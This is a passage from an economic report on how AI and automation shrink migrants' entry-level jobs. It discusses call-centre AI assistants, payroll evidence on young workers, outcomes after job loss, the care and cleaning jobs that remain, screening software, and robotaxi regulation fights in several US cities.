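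A few topics can make up most of a support agent's work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, analysed about 3 million support chats at a company that sells business software to small American firms. Half were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and 16 topics covered more than 90%. The rest included questions about subjects such as international tax treaties.

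As of 2026, a chat system can read a customer's message, look up the account and write a reply. A voice system does the same after turning the caller's speech into text, then reads its reply aloud. Either can change a booking or issue a refund if the company permits it. Human agents mostly handle queries that the system can't resolve or isn't allowed to decide, and customers who insist on talking to a person.

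Companies make large claims about these systems, and such claims also help to impress investors. The payment company Klarna, for example, has said its assistant can do the work of hundreds of agents, according to 7news' *Teleperformance says it is entering a new phase centred on artificial intelligence*.

In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published an estimate for about 800 occupations based on what people use Claude for at work. Customer service representatives came second, behind computer programmers, with a score of 70.1%, as The Decoder reports. (In the British ranking described earlier, which did not measure actual use, customer service staff were among the *least* exposed.)

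The 70% score reflects how much of the job's time goes to tasks that people use Claude for, not how much of the job AI does. Anthropic counts a task in full if people mostly have Claude do it automatically, and as half if they mostly use Claude as a helper, then weights each task by the time it takes. An occupation with 50% of its time in automated tasks and 40% in assisted ones would score 50 + 20 = 70%. A task counts once enough companies use Claude for it, even if most call centres still leave it to people.

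### Which migrants the work suits

Agents need to speak the customers' language but not necessarily the local one, so companies can serve customers in many countries from a single multilingual hub. The French company Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre group, has more than 12,000 staff of 109 nationalities in Greece, according to its *Flexible Solutions to make each customer interaction*. They work in 42 languages and dialects.

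Solomon's *The “best kept secret” of multinational call center employees* describes Jerome, a multinational call centre employee who works on a German project in Athens. The company has kept renewing his three-month contract. He previously worked for its Portuguese subsidiary in Lisbon. He finds his current workload light, but says that everything depends on the client.

Inkyfada's *At Teleperformance in Greece, Tunisians' conditions are hanging by a thread* (2024) reports that hundreds of Tunisians took jobs there hoping for better lives, but that many found the work exhausting, the contracts precarious and their rights as non-Europeans limited.

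A hub job gives a newcomer a wage at once, but it may do little for integration in Greece. Someone who speaks German to customers and English to colleagues gets no practice in Greek at work, and the colleagues are unlikely to know many Greek employers. Jerome's move from Lisbon suggests that the experience is most useful for getting a job at another hub.

People deported from the United States do similar work in Mexico and Central America. The owner and almost all the agents at EZ Call Center in Tijuana are deportees, according to the BBC's *Deported gang members get second chance at call centre*. One agent, Alberto, had nearly forgotten his Spanish when he arrived and was hired for his English. Most deportees are back in their country of birth, so they are no longer migrants in the sense used here, but someone who grew up in Los Angeles can face much the same barriers in Tijuana as a newcomer.

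Reports differ on how well call centres pay deportees. The BBC says the Tijuana job isn't well paid, apart from commissions, while Courthouse News' *The deportation-to-call-center pipeline, and the makings of a Mexican Dream* says deportees like the above-average wages. Both can be right, since a wage can be low for a fluent English speaker and still high for Mexico. In CBS News' *Deported from the U.S., now answering your calls*, a deportee in El Salvador says the work is among the best ways for a deportee to earn a living. Viewpoint Magazine's *Deportation as Outsourcing in El Salvador’s Call Center Industry* (2018) is more critical, arguing that deportation supplies the industry with workers whose years in the United States trained them for it.

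### AI as an assistant

The best evidence that AI can help beginners comes from support agents at a software company. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received an AI assistant during the study, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used an early GPT model, further trained on the company's chats, with the best agents' conversations marked as examples. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

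The company had a limited budget and only two people to run the training sessions, so agents in the same team started using the tool at different times. The economists compared the change in each agent's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. Managers chose who went first, which could have distorted the comparison, but a small pilot with random assignment gave similar results.

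With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2. The gains went almost entirely to weaker and newer agents:

| Agents | Effect on problems resolved per hour |
| --- | --- |
| All | +15% |
| Least skilled fifth | +36% |
| Most skilled fifth | No gain |
| Less than one month in the job | About +0.7 problems |
| More than a year in the job | No gain |

Agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that others took eight to ten months to reach. With the tool, the most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower customer ratings, perhaps because they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found signs that an assistant can disrupt the best agents'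 work.

Beginners seem to have learned from the tool rather than just copied it. When it was down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely showed this gain, and the estimates are imprecise because outages were rare.

A call centre may be more willing to hire a newcomer who becomes useful after two months than one who needs eight. Industry estimates put turnover at 60% a year and the cost of each departure at $10,000 to $20,000, so faster training is valuable. But a company whose agents each do 15% more work can also serve the same number of customers with 13% fewer agents. The study had no data on hiring, total employment or wages at the company it examined, so it can't show which effect was larger.

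### What the assistant did for agents' English

About 80% of the agents worked in the Philippines, where many people speak English fluently but use some expressions that Americans don't. The economists had Google's AI model Gemini rate the agents' messages from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to understand and how much they read like the writing of a native speaker of American English. Most scores were already above 4, but they rose after agents got the assistant, and more so in the Philippines than in the United States.

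This is encouraging for migrants whose grammar is good but whose phrasing sounds foreign. However, the messages Gemini rated included text that agents had taken from the assistant, so the scores don't show how well the agents would write alone. The agents also worked by chat, whereas on the phone an agent has to read suggestions while listening to the caller, and the software can't supply the accent or timing.

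### When AI takes the simple queries

An AI system that answers customers directly changes which queries are left for people. Suppose a call centre gets 100 queries an hour, of which 60 are simple, 30 are account problems and 10 are complaints. If AI resolves 45 of the simple ones, agents get the other 55, and only 15 of those are simple. A beginner who can manage only simple queries could previously have handled 60% of the agents' queries, but can now handle 27%.

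The company then has less reason to hire beginners, and those it hires start with harder calls. An angry customer with a complicated bill speaks fast, interrupts and expects tact. Handling such a call in a second language is much harder than reading out a delivery date. Migrants who speak the language well but imperfectly could therefore lose more than native speakers who are equally new to the job.

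An AI assistant could partly make up for the loss of simple queries on which beginners learn. In the software company's chats, the assistant saved the most time on fairly uncommon problems, 14% compared with about 10% on the most routine. A company could therefore automate the simple queries and still train beginners on harder ones with the assistant's help. However, it may choose not to, since hiring an experienced agent from a competitor may be cheaper.

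### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

If AI is removing beginners' jobs, employment should fall among young people in the occupations most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a fall in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

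Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. When the three economists first published this finding in August 2025, the shortfall by the same measure was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

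Customer support is among the occupations where young people's employment fell. The decline comes from reduced hiring, because young workers in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose them more often than others. It is largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

Anthropic found a weaker version of the same pattern in a national household survey. Since ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 have started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in these occupations, but that measure may miss young people who never get a first job, because those who return to school or take other work don't count as unemployed customer service agents.

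### Interest rates, education and offshoring

Some economists suspect that higher interest rates caused the drop in hiring, since American rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested this by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to interest rates. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, the same as without the adjustment. Their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the harm that higher rates did to office work. But the gap kept widening after rates began to fall, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

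Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point drop shrank to 9 points, so some of it may reflect a weak market for graduates in general. This objection is weaker for call centres, where few jobs require a diploma. Among occupations with few graduates, those exposed to AI still did worse, and the difference extended to workers up to age 30.

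The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The survey increase could be due to chance. Exposed occupations had started losing ground before ChatGPT was released, after a boom during the pandemic. The three economists describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them.

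Offshoring, which means moving work to a cheaper country, is another possible explanation for job losses in call centres. Salesforce cut 4,000 customer service jobs as it adopted AI, but Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that call-centre employment overseas has kept growing, citing an industry association in the Philippines. By contrast, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak by October 2026. The decline began in high-income countries, which fits offshoring as well as AI. But call-centre jobs in middle-income countries have since stalled or declined while other office jobs there grew, and offshoring from richer countries should have increased call-centre employment there.

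The causes are just as hard to separate at individual sites. In *Is AI causing job losses in Barcelona call centers?*, Häzaq (2025) blames both AI and cheaper countries for closures in the city, including one company's plan to lay off nearly 600 people. Barcelona's call centres used to attract foreign staff. The Portugal Post reports that Teleperformance gave "structural reasons" for about 200 layoffs in Portugal, while unnamed insiders pointed to automation. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks restructuring, attributes the end of a 387-person unit in A Coruña, Spain, to Microsoft's decision to close two support campaigns. Sites like these can lose most of their work when one client leaves, for whatever reason.

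Foreign call-centre agents in Barcelona are out of work whether their jobs are automated or moved to another country. The difference matters to deportees in Tijuana, because offshoring brings call-centre work to Mexico, while automation could remove it.

### Companies that cut staff and hired again

Most customer service departments have not cut jobs because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 managers by the research company Gartner. In the survey, 21% said their organisation had cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size, these cuts would equal about 3.5% of their combined agents.

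Of all the managers, 7% said their organisation had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% said it planned to within 18 months. Gartner's analysts say companies end up rehiring when they cut staff based on what they expect AI to do, before it has shown that it can. They predict that half of the companies that cut staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Gartner didn't name the companies, so nobody else can check why each one rehired.

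Rehiring may not help beginners much. If AI has failed at the difficult queries, the company needs people who can handle them, and former agents already know its products. As in warehouses, hiring freezes probably matter more to newcomers than layoffs do. They are also more common, with 45% of managers in the survey reporting a freeze and 20% reporting forced reductions.

### What can be inferred about migrants

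None of these studies separates migrants from other workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared agents by the country they worked in. A Filipino agent in Manila is not a migrant, and one who had moved to the company's American offices would count as American. The payroll study has results by age, sex and region but not by birthplace, and Anthropic's analysis of hiring compares age groups.

Age is a poor measure of how new a migrant is to the local labour market. A 35-year-old who arrived last year needs a beginner's job as much as a 23-year-old does, but the payroll study groups her with experienced workers because of her age. Most people her age have been in the labour market for over a decade, so their steady employment could hide a sharp fall in the hiring of recent arrivals. If employers are hiring fewer beginners of every age, newcomers have probably lost openings too.

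Official American figures are too broad to show how many call-centre agents are migrants. But migrants hold many of the jobs in call-centre hubs, so they would bear much of any job loss there.

Hubs may also be vulnerable because they sell language skills. A company pays to bring German speakers to Athens because it can't find enough of them there, and a system that can handle calls in German would remove that need. Someone who moved to Greece for the job could lose both their income and their main reason for being in the country, with little Greek to help them find other work. The hubs are still recruiting, however, and IntouchCX's *+120 New Job Opportunities* (2026) advertised more than 120 posts in Athens in May for people who speak English and German.

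Tax records could provide better data. The American tax records that economists used to study Uber's effect on taxi drivers include place of birth. If researchers could link similar records to employers' payrolls and workers' dates of arrival, they could see whether call centres that adopt AI hire fewer recent migrants, and whether the migrants they do hire stay longer.

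## Where newcomers go when entry jobs shrink

Fayaz Niamati, who helps newcomers in Australia find work, used to refer them to a nearby warehouse. He says in AMES Australia's *Migrant jobs at risk from AI* (2026) that automation has since removed many of the jobs there. The people he would have sent can look for a different entry job, move to another region, work for themselves, try for a better job, stay unemployed or leave the country.

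Migrants who had a warehouse job and lost it face the same choices, but they have local experience and perhaps a reference. Researchers can also follow them in employment records. Hardly anyone has studied newcomers who never got a warehouse job, so most of the evidence comes from people who lost a job for any reason, or from whole regions.

### Losing a job costs migrants more

Bratsberg, Raaum and Røed (2016), in *Job Loss and Immigrant Labor Market Performance*, studied people who worked for private companies in Norway between 1994 and 2010. They focused on bankruptcies because workers who lose their jobs when a whole company fails rarely lose them because of their own poor performance. Job loss reduced later employment and earnings more than twice as much for immigrants from ten poorer countries, including Pakistan, Iraq and Somalia, as for native-born workers. These immigrants were also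 about twice as likely to lose a job. Together, these differences account for about 60% of the gap between the two groups in the share who had dropped out of work three years later.

A quick first job doesn't guarantee lasting employment. Among men from these countries, 72% had work eight years after arriving in Norway, but only 62% did after 20 years. Refugees in Denmark who start work quickly also run a high risk of redundancy and struggle to find another job, according to Nordic Co-operation's *The right job measures will lower the refugee bill*.

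Balgová and Illing (2024), in *The Labor Market Costs of Job Displacement by Migrant Status*, made a stricter comparison in Germany by matching migrants who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2001 and 2011 with native-born colleagues from the same workplace and occupation who had similar education and pay. Over the next five years, the native-born workers lost 52% of their earnings on average, and the migrants lost a further 9%. In the year of the layoff, migrants were 6 percentage points less likely to find new work, and those who found it earned 13% less than their former colleagues. The difference is smaller than in Norway, probably in part because the matching removes differences in occupation and employer that also make job loss worse for migrants.

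The German migrants were no less willing than their colleagues to work full-time, change occupation or look further from home. But they ended up at lower-paying companies, which explains about 12% of the initial wage gap. They also relied more on former colleagues to find work, and the migrants among those colleagues tended to have worse jobs. Much of the gap remains unexplained.

Preliminary American results look different. *The Role of Immigration in Automation-Induced Displacement and Re-employment*, an abstract for a conference in August 2026, uses a national household survey covering 2014 to 2025. Immigrants were more likely than native-born workers to lose their jobs but found new ones faster, especially if they had worked in highly automated industries. The results don't adjust for differences between the groups or show what the new jobs paid. Some immigrants may have returned to work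 sooner because they took the first job on offer instead of waiting for a better one.

The country matters as well. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) finds that, among workers in general, earnings losses after a layoff are about three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer people find another job.

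### Who can afford to wait, and who leaves

All the migrants in the German study had worked there for at least a year, so they could claim the same unemployment insurance as their native-born colleagues in the first year after the layoff. A newcomer who loses a job after a few months may not qualify, and one who has never worked in the country has no local earnings on which to base a claim.

Suppose a nurse needs six months to get her foreign licence recognised. She has $4,000 in savings and spends $2,000 a month, so after two months she has to take whatever job she can get. With a benefit of $1,500 a month, her savings would last eight months, long enough to complete the process. A fairly small payment could therefore determine whether she returns to nursing or cleans offices.

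Bratsberg and colleagues warn that an insecure first job may entitle migrants to just enough benefits to start a cycle between benefits and more insecure jobs. They add that Norwegian benefits typically exceed what migrants from poor countries could earn at home, so these migrants have little reason to return.

The migrants most likely to leave are those with good prospects elsewhere, while refugees often can't safely go home. In Norway, western Europeans were more likely than other workers to leave the country after their employer failed. In Germany, migrants were 5.5 percentage points more likely than their native-born colleagues to be missing from the records five years after a layoff, and those from richer countries were missing more often. Some had probably gone home, while others may have become self-employed.

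These departures can make integration look more successful than it is. In Germany, the unemployment gap between displaced migrants and their colleagues began to shrink in the second year, but only because migrants were leaving the records. The employment gap stayed the same.

Self-employment is a weaker fallback than it used to be. Someone who lost a factory job could once rent a car and drive it for a living, but robotaxis now compete for those fares. The experience of American taxi drivers after Uber suggests that drivers who leave the trade don't necessarily find other work.

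### Moving away from the robots

Moving to another part of the country is a common response to automation, at least among immigrants in the United States. Chopra and Mukherji compared 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2015. They used a shift-share design to isolate the effect of industrial robots on people with no education beyond high school, whom they call low-skilled.

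One more robot per thousand workers in an area reduced the ten-year growth of its low-skilled immigrant population by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 1.04 points for low-skilled native-born people. Immigrant numbers were rising fast across the country, so slower growth doesn't mean that immigrants abandoned these areas. Moves within the United States explain about 61% of the effect, split almost equally between more immigrants leaving and fewer moving in.

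Moving didn't fully make up for the lost jobs. The same robot reduced employment growth by 6.53 points for low-skilled immigrants and 1.30 points for low-skilled native-born workers. It reduced their wage growth by 2.67 and 1.11 points, respectively. Some immigrants over 40 responded by attending college, which raised the share enrolled by 0.15 points, and most of these students kept working.

The effects fell mainly on long-settled immigrants. Population growth dropped by 10.5 points among those who had lived in the country for more than 20 years, but showed no clear change among recent arrivals. Chopra and Mukherji suggest that new arrivals worsened the robots' effect on earlier immigrants by competing mostly with them. Recent arrivals in areas with more robots also tended to speak better English. The study is therefore better evidence of how settled immigrants adjust than of what newcomers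 do.

When immigrants left or stayed away, fewer people competed for the remaining jobs, which helped low-skilled native-born workers a little. The estimates imply that robots reduced these workers' wages by about 1.25% in a typical area, where low-skilled immigrants made up 0.9% of the population, compared with 1.32% in an area with a share of 0.5%. In areas with a share of 2.1%, the loss was nearly 0.3 percentage points smaller than in areas with 0.5%. Native-born employment did not clearly benefit overall, though workers over 40 kept slightly more of their jobs.

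The study compares places instead of following people, so it can't show whether those who moved found good jobs. Moving also helps only if automation is local. Robotaxis arrive city by city, so a driver can avoid them for a while by moving to a city that doesn't have them yet. Translation software reaches every city at once, so a translator who moves from Chicago to Houston faces the same competition there.

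### The entry jobs that remain

Care is the largest source of new entry jobs in the United States. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports an official projection of 847,300 more home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035, about one in seven of the jobs the economy is expected to add. Over the same period, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) show office and administrative work losing 752,100 jobs.

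Cleaning, construction and kitchen work also remain open to many newcomers. The four kinds of work differ in what they demand and pay:

| Work | Local language | Licence | US median pay, 2024 | Mostly done by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home care | Often needed | Short training, sometimes a certificate | $34,900 | Women |
| Cleaning | Little | Rarely | Usually low | Women |
| Construction | Little for labourers, apart from safety warnings | Needed for some trades, such as electrician | Usually the highest of the four | Men |
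| Kitchens | Little | Sometimes a food-hygiene certificate | $36,830 for restaurant cooks | Men and women |

Many drivers and warehouse workers would earn less in care work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* gives a median wage of $16.78 an hour, about 16% less than the median for transport and material moving in the same year. Employers typically want a high-school diploma or equivalent, don't require experience, and train aides on the job.

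The language barrier is also higher in personal care than in a warehouse. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal care aides*, only 16.5% of these aides had a supervisor nearby in 2025. An aide who finds a client on the floor has to phone for help and explain what happened. An aide who works alone also has fewer colleagues who can recommend her for another job. Promotion may require formal qualifications, as it tends to in Sweden.

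Men who lose driving jobs may be reluctant to move into care, and some clients prefer a woman to wash and dress them. Construction may appeal more to these men, but the work is physically hard, and jobs rise and fall with the amount of building. Cleaning is easy to enter, and AI has so far changed it little, but it offers few routes to better pay.

Kitchen jobs are harder to judge. In the previous round of projections, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest Growing Occupations* forecast 217,000 more restaurant cooks between 2024 and 2034. In Australia, however, the economist Ian Pringle expects hospitality and retail to lose 80,000 to 100,000 jobs in five years, about 30% of them held by migrants. AMES Australia, which helps migrants and refugees settle, commissioned his analysis. Many of the tasks he considers vulnerable, such as taking orders and billing, happen at the counter, so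 dishwashers may be safer than cashiers. He also expects agriculture and construction to lose 35,000 to 45,000 jobs, and rates health care as the safest sector.

The American projections are a weak guide to 2035. The Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It says AI could speed progress up but considers the effects on jobs very uncertain. The previous round also forecast 235,000 more stockers and order fillers, the kind of work Amazon is trying to automate. The Bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections can't show how many people will look for these jobs and not find one.

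### Why the remaining jobs may pay less

When some entry jobs disappear, more people apply for the others. Economists call this crowding. Employers with more applicants can fill vacancies at lower pay, so automation can reduce cleaners' wages even if no machine can do their job.

Suppose a city has 10,000 cleaning and kitchen jobs that pay $16 an hour, and 2,000 former drivers and warehouse workers start looking for the same work. If employers hire 2% more people for each 1% fall in pay, everyone can find a job once pay has dropped by 10%, to $14.40. With a minimum wage of $15, pay can fall by only 6.25%, which creates 1,250 jobs. The minimum wage therefore limits the pay cut for those who have jobs but leaves 750 people without one. Newcomers are likely to be among those 750, because the former drivers and warehouse workers have local references.

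The wage results from American commuting zones fit this explanation. Native-born workers' pay fell less where more immigrants could move away, and settled immigrants, who competed most directly with new arrivals, lost the most. But these are effects of industrial robots on local economies, and nobody appears to have measured how much robotaxis or warehouse robots have lowered the pay of cleaners and kitchen workers.

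Growing demand can offset crowding. If the city above also needed 2,000 more care aides, and the displaced workers could do the job, pay wouldn't have to fall. Language classes and short care courses can therefore help even people who don't take them, because fewer people would compete for cleaning jobs.

### Software that screens applicants

Newcomers who apply for the remaining jobs may first have to pass a software screening. The software could reject applicants whose school is not on its list or who have a gap in their work history, as refugees often do because of the asylum process. In a recorded interview, speech-to-text software could mistranscribe an unfamiliar accent, and the answers could then score too low.

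Few studies have tested how often this happens to migrants. The Swedish experiments described earlier measured how employers replied to applications, but did not separate decisions made by software from those made by people. In Heck (2026), *Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, an American worker describes getting automated rejections almost instantly. The speed suggests that a program made the decisions, but it does not show why, and a human recruiter might have rejected him too.

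In a fair test, researchers would give the same program pairs of applications that differ only in the country of the applicant's school, and count how many of each kind it passed. They could repeat this with gaps in employment, and with recordings of people reading the same answers in different accents. They would then need to compare the results with human recruiters' decisions, since recruiters also discriminate.

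### When the middle rung disappears

Automation can also hurt newcomers whose own jobs survive, by removing the better jobs they would have moved into. In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) call these jobs gateway occupations, meaning jobs that people can reach from low-paid work and that lead to better-paid work. They identified gateways by combining data on wages, skill similarity between occupations, and how workers change jobs. Heck says the analysis covered 130 million job changes over ten years, estimated from a national survey.

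Customer service is one example of a gateway occupation. Cashiers, receptionists and couriers move into it, and customer service staff move on to become human resources assistants or sales representatives. About 60 million Americans work in gateway occupations, and 62% of them have no four-year degree. Nearly 11 million workers without a degree are in gateway occupations that rank in the top quarter for AI exposure. About half of the routes from gateway occupations to better-paid ones are also highly exposed.

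If companies automate customer service but still need cashiers, the cashiers keep their jobs but have fewer chances of promotion. Fewer promotions also mean fewer openings for newcomers. Suppose a town has 1,000 cashiers. Each year 100 of them move into customer service and another 100 leave for other reasons, which creates 200 vacancies. If only 20 a year can move into customer service, vacancies fall by 40% to 120, even though the town still has 1,000 cashier jobs.

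A gateway job can also survive but teach people less. Heck gives the example of customer service staff who supervise an AI system instead of taking calls. They no longer get better at calming angry customers, and may discover years later that they don't qualify for the next job. Migrants would also lose practice in the local language. But AI could open other jobs, such as tax preparer or computer support specialist, to people with less training.

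The exposure figures count both possibilities, so they don't predict how many routes will close. They also leave out physical robots because they are based on how people use Claude. In Cincinnati, 24.1% of workers without a degree are in highly exposed gateway jobs, compared with 35.5% in Palm Bay, Florida. Heck and colleagues suggest that gateway jobs in the Midwest involve more logistics. Logistics work is protected from chatbots but not necessarily from warehouse robots.

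None of these counts separates migrants from other workers. A courier who speaks little English may never have been able to move into customer service. An engineer with a foreign degree who drives a taxi is presumably recorded as a graduate, even if no employer recognises the degree.

Swedish data track migrants over a period when lower-middle-paid jobs were disappearing. In *Immigrants' Prospects on the Labor Market, Occupational Change, and Unequal Opportunities*, Berglund, Elgenius and colleagues (2025) ranked 113 groups of occupations by pay and divided them into five bands, each with a fifth of all workers in 1998–2000. They counted who worked in the same occupations in 2012–2014. The lowest-paid band, which includes care and restaurant work, stayed the same size. The next band, which includes assembly workers and office clerks, lost more than 80,000 jobs, or 11%. The two highest-paid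 bands gained about 490,000.

About 120,000 more foreign-born people worked in the lowest-paid band by the later period, while the number of Swedish-born people there fell by a similar amount:

| | 1998–2000 | 2012–2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign-born share of all workers | 9% | 16% |
| Foreign-born share of the lowest-paid band | 12% | 26% |
| Foreign-born share of the highest-paid band | 8% | 13% |
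| Chance that a worker from outside Europe was in the lowest-paid band, 0–5 years after arrival | 60% | 59% |
| The same, 11–20 years after arrival | 33% | 42% |

(The chances in the last two rows are for workers of average age and education. For Swedish-born workers, the chance was about 15% in both periods.)

Part of the increase in the lowest-paid band reflects a larger migrant population. But the last two rows show that newcomers from outside Europe started in similar positions in both periods, while those who had been in Sweden for more than a decade were less likely to have moved up in the later period. The long-settled migrants in the two periods may have been different kinds of migrants, since the earlier group had mostly arrived in the 1980s and the later group in the 1990s and early 2000s.

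Over two-year periods, Berglund and colleagues also tracked people who worked in the lowest-paid band at any point. About 11% followed a path into the three highest-paid bands in the earlier period, compared with 4% in the later one. Migrants from outside the EU had been more likely than Swedish-born workers to make this move, but by 2012–2014 they no longer were. The paths are not fully comparable between the periods, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

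Automation may have removed some of the clerical and assembly jobs that people used to move into. But the researchers didn't measure technology directly, and companies were also moving work abroad. The Swedish government had also cut back on training for unemployed people and subsidised low-paid jobs instead, which may have helped migrants find work without preparing them for better jobs.

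## Policies that slow automation or share its costs

Governments can slow the loss of entry jobs or make someone other than the workers pay for it. They can require a person in the vehicle, limit the number of driverless cars, tax machines or rides, compensate people already in the trade, or oblige companies to retrain and hire the people they replace. Most recent proposals concern robotaxis, and few have become law. Even so, American drivers have kept robotaxis out of some large cities, mainly where a driverless service needs new legislation to start, because there they only have to block a bill.

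### Requiring a person in the car

Minnesota has no specific rules on driverless cars, so drivers in Minneapolis needed a new law to keep the cars out. *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026) describes an ordinance that four council members proposed in September 2026. From October 2027, it would have required every robotaxi to have a licensed driver in the driver's seat, earning at least the minimum wage, and every operator to hold a city licence.

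Robin Wonsley, one of the four, said the aim was public safety and "protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation" (Hughes, 2026, *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*). Politicians who defend drivers' jobs seldom mention migrants so directly.

The Minneapolis City Council approved the driverless vehicle ordinance on 1 October, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Two weeks later the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026), supporters will try again, and neighbouring St. Paul has ordered a study of possible rules, including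 worker protections.

Frey called the ordinance a back-door ban, and Waymo called it a de facto one. They are probably right, because an operator would have to pay for both the sensors and the driver, which would cost more than running an ordinary taxi. Hughes suggests Uber drivers who lost their passengers could become monitors. A newcomer might prefer that job, since it pays a wage and doesn't require renting a car. But few such jobs would exist if the ordinance kept robotaxis away, so it would mainly have preserved ordinary driving jobs.

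Truck drivers have tried the same approach. In 2023 and 2024, the Teamsters supported California bills that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed both bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them.

### New York and Massachusetts

New York's drivers started from a stronger position, because no company may run a driverless service there without the state's approval. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial pilot programs outside New York City. Cities such as Buffalo could have opted in, and each company would have paid $1 million to take part. She withdrew the plan in February. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to an unusual alliance of unions, safety campaigners and the Uber-backed Independent Drivers Guild. Two legislators from the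 Bronx have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and its taxi lobby are also opposed (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Waymo's permit to test cars in the city with a person at the wheel has expired. In September, A Better Road Forward, a group Waymo funds, began campaigning to change the law. Waymo spent about $1.1 million lobbying in the state in the first half of the year (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Uber and a group it backs spent over ten times as much, mostly on car insurance rules.

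New York matters more to migrants than any other American city because nearly all its for-hire drivers were born abroad. But the block on robotaxis protects newcomers less than other drivers, because newcomers usually rent their cars. If fares stay high while licensed cars stay scarce, the owners can charge more rent and take part of the benefit.

In spring 2026, Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey removed from an economic development bill a provision that would have legalised driverless ride-hailing. She did so after opposition from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). The campaign continued in October, when drivers' unions rallied against Waymo and several groups testified about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions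 rally against Waymo*).

### Washington's attempt at a bargain

The most detailed attempt to let robotaxis in while sharing the costs came from Washington, D.C. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, introduced a bill in May 2026 and revised it in November. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, lists its main terms:

- Each operator could run at most 200 cars, with a limit of 800 across the city. Raising the limit would take another law.
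- Operators would pay 7.5 cents a mile and $750 per vehicle.
- After administrative costs, half the money would go to public transport. For three years, a quarter would go to retraining displaced drivers for jobs in the driverless-car industry, and a quarter to transport for disabled people.
- App drivers could form a union and bargain collectively, a right that independent contractors generally lack under federal law. So could contractors who repair the robotaxis.

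Even if the council had passed the bill in 2026, paid rides would probably not have started before 2028. Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, still warned against rushing the legislation during what she called a jobs crisis (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). The committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate over job losses and public safety. Drivers keep their passengers for now, but they don't get the bill's cap, retraining money or right to bargain, and a later bill may offer them less.

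The retraining money would have been small relative to the number of jobs lost. The earlier figures for stops and mileage suggest that Waymo's Californian fleet drives at most about 170 miles per car a day. At that rate, 800 cars would bring in about $3.7 million a year in mileage fees, including $930,000 for retraining. At 24 rides a day each, those cars could replace 960 drivers who each give 20 rides a day, if all the passengers would otherwise have used a human driver. That leaves a little under $1,000 a year for each lost driving job. By the rough estimate made earlier, robotaxis also create only about one job for every ten they replace, so most of those drivers could not have moved into the new robotaxi jobs even with retraining.

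### Uber's alliance with a union

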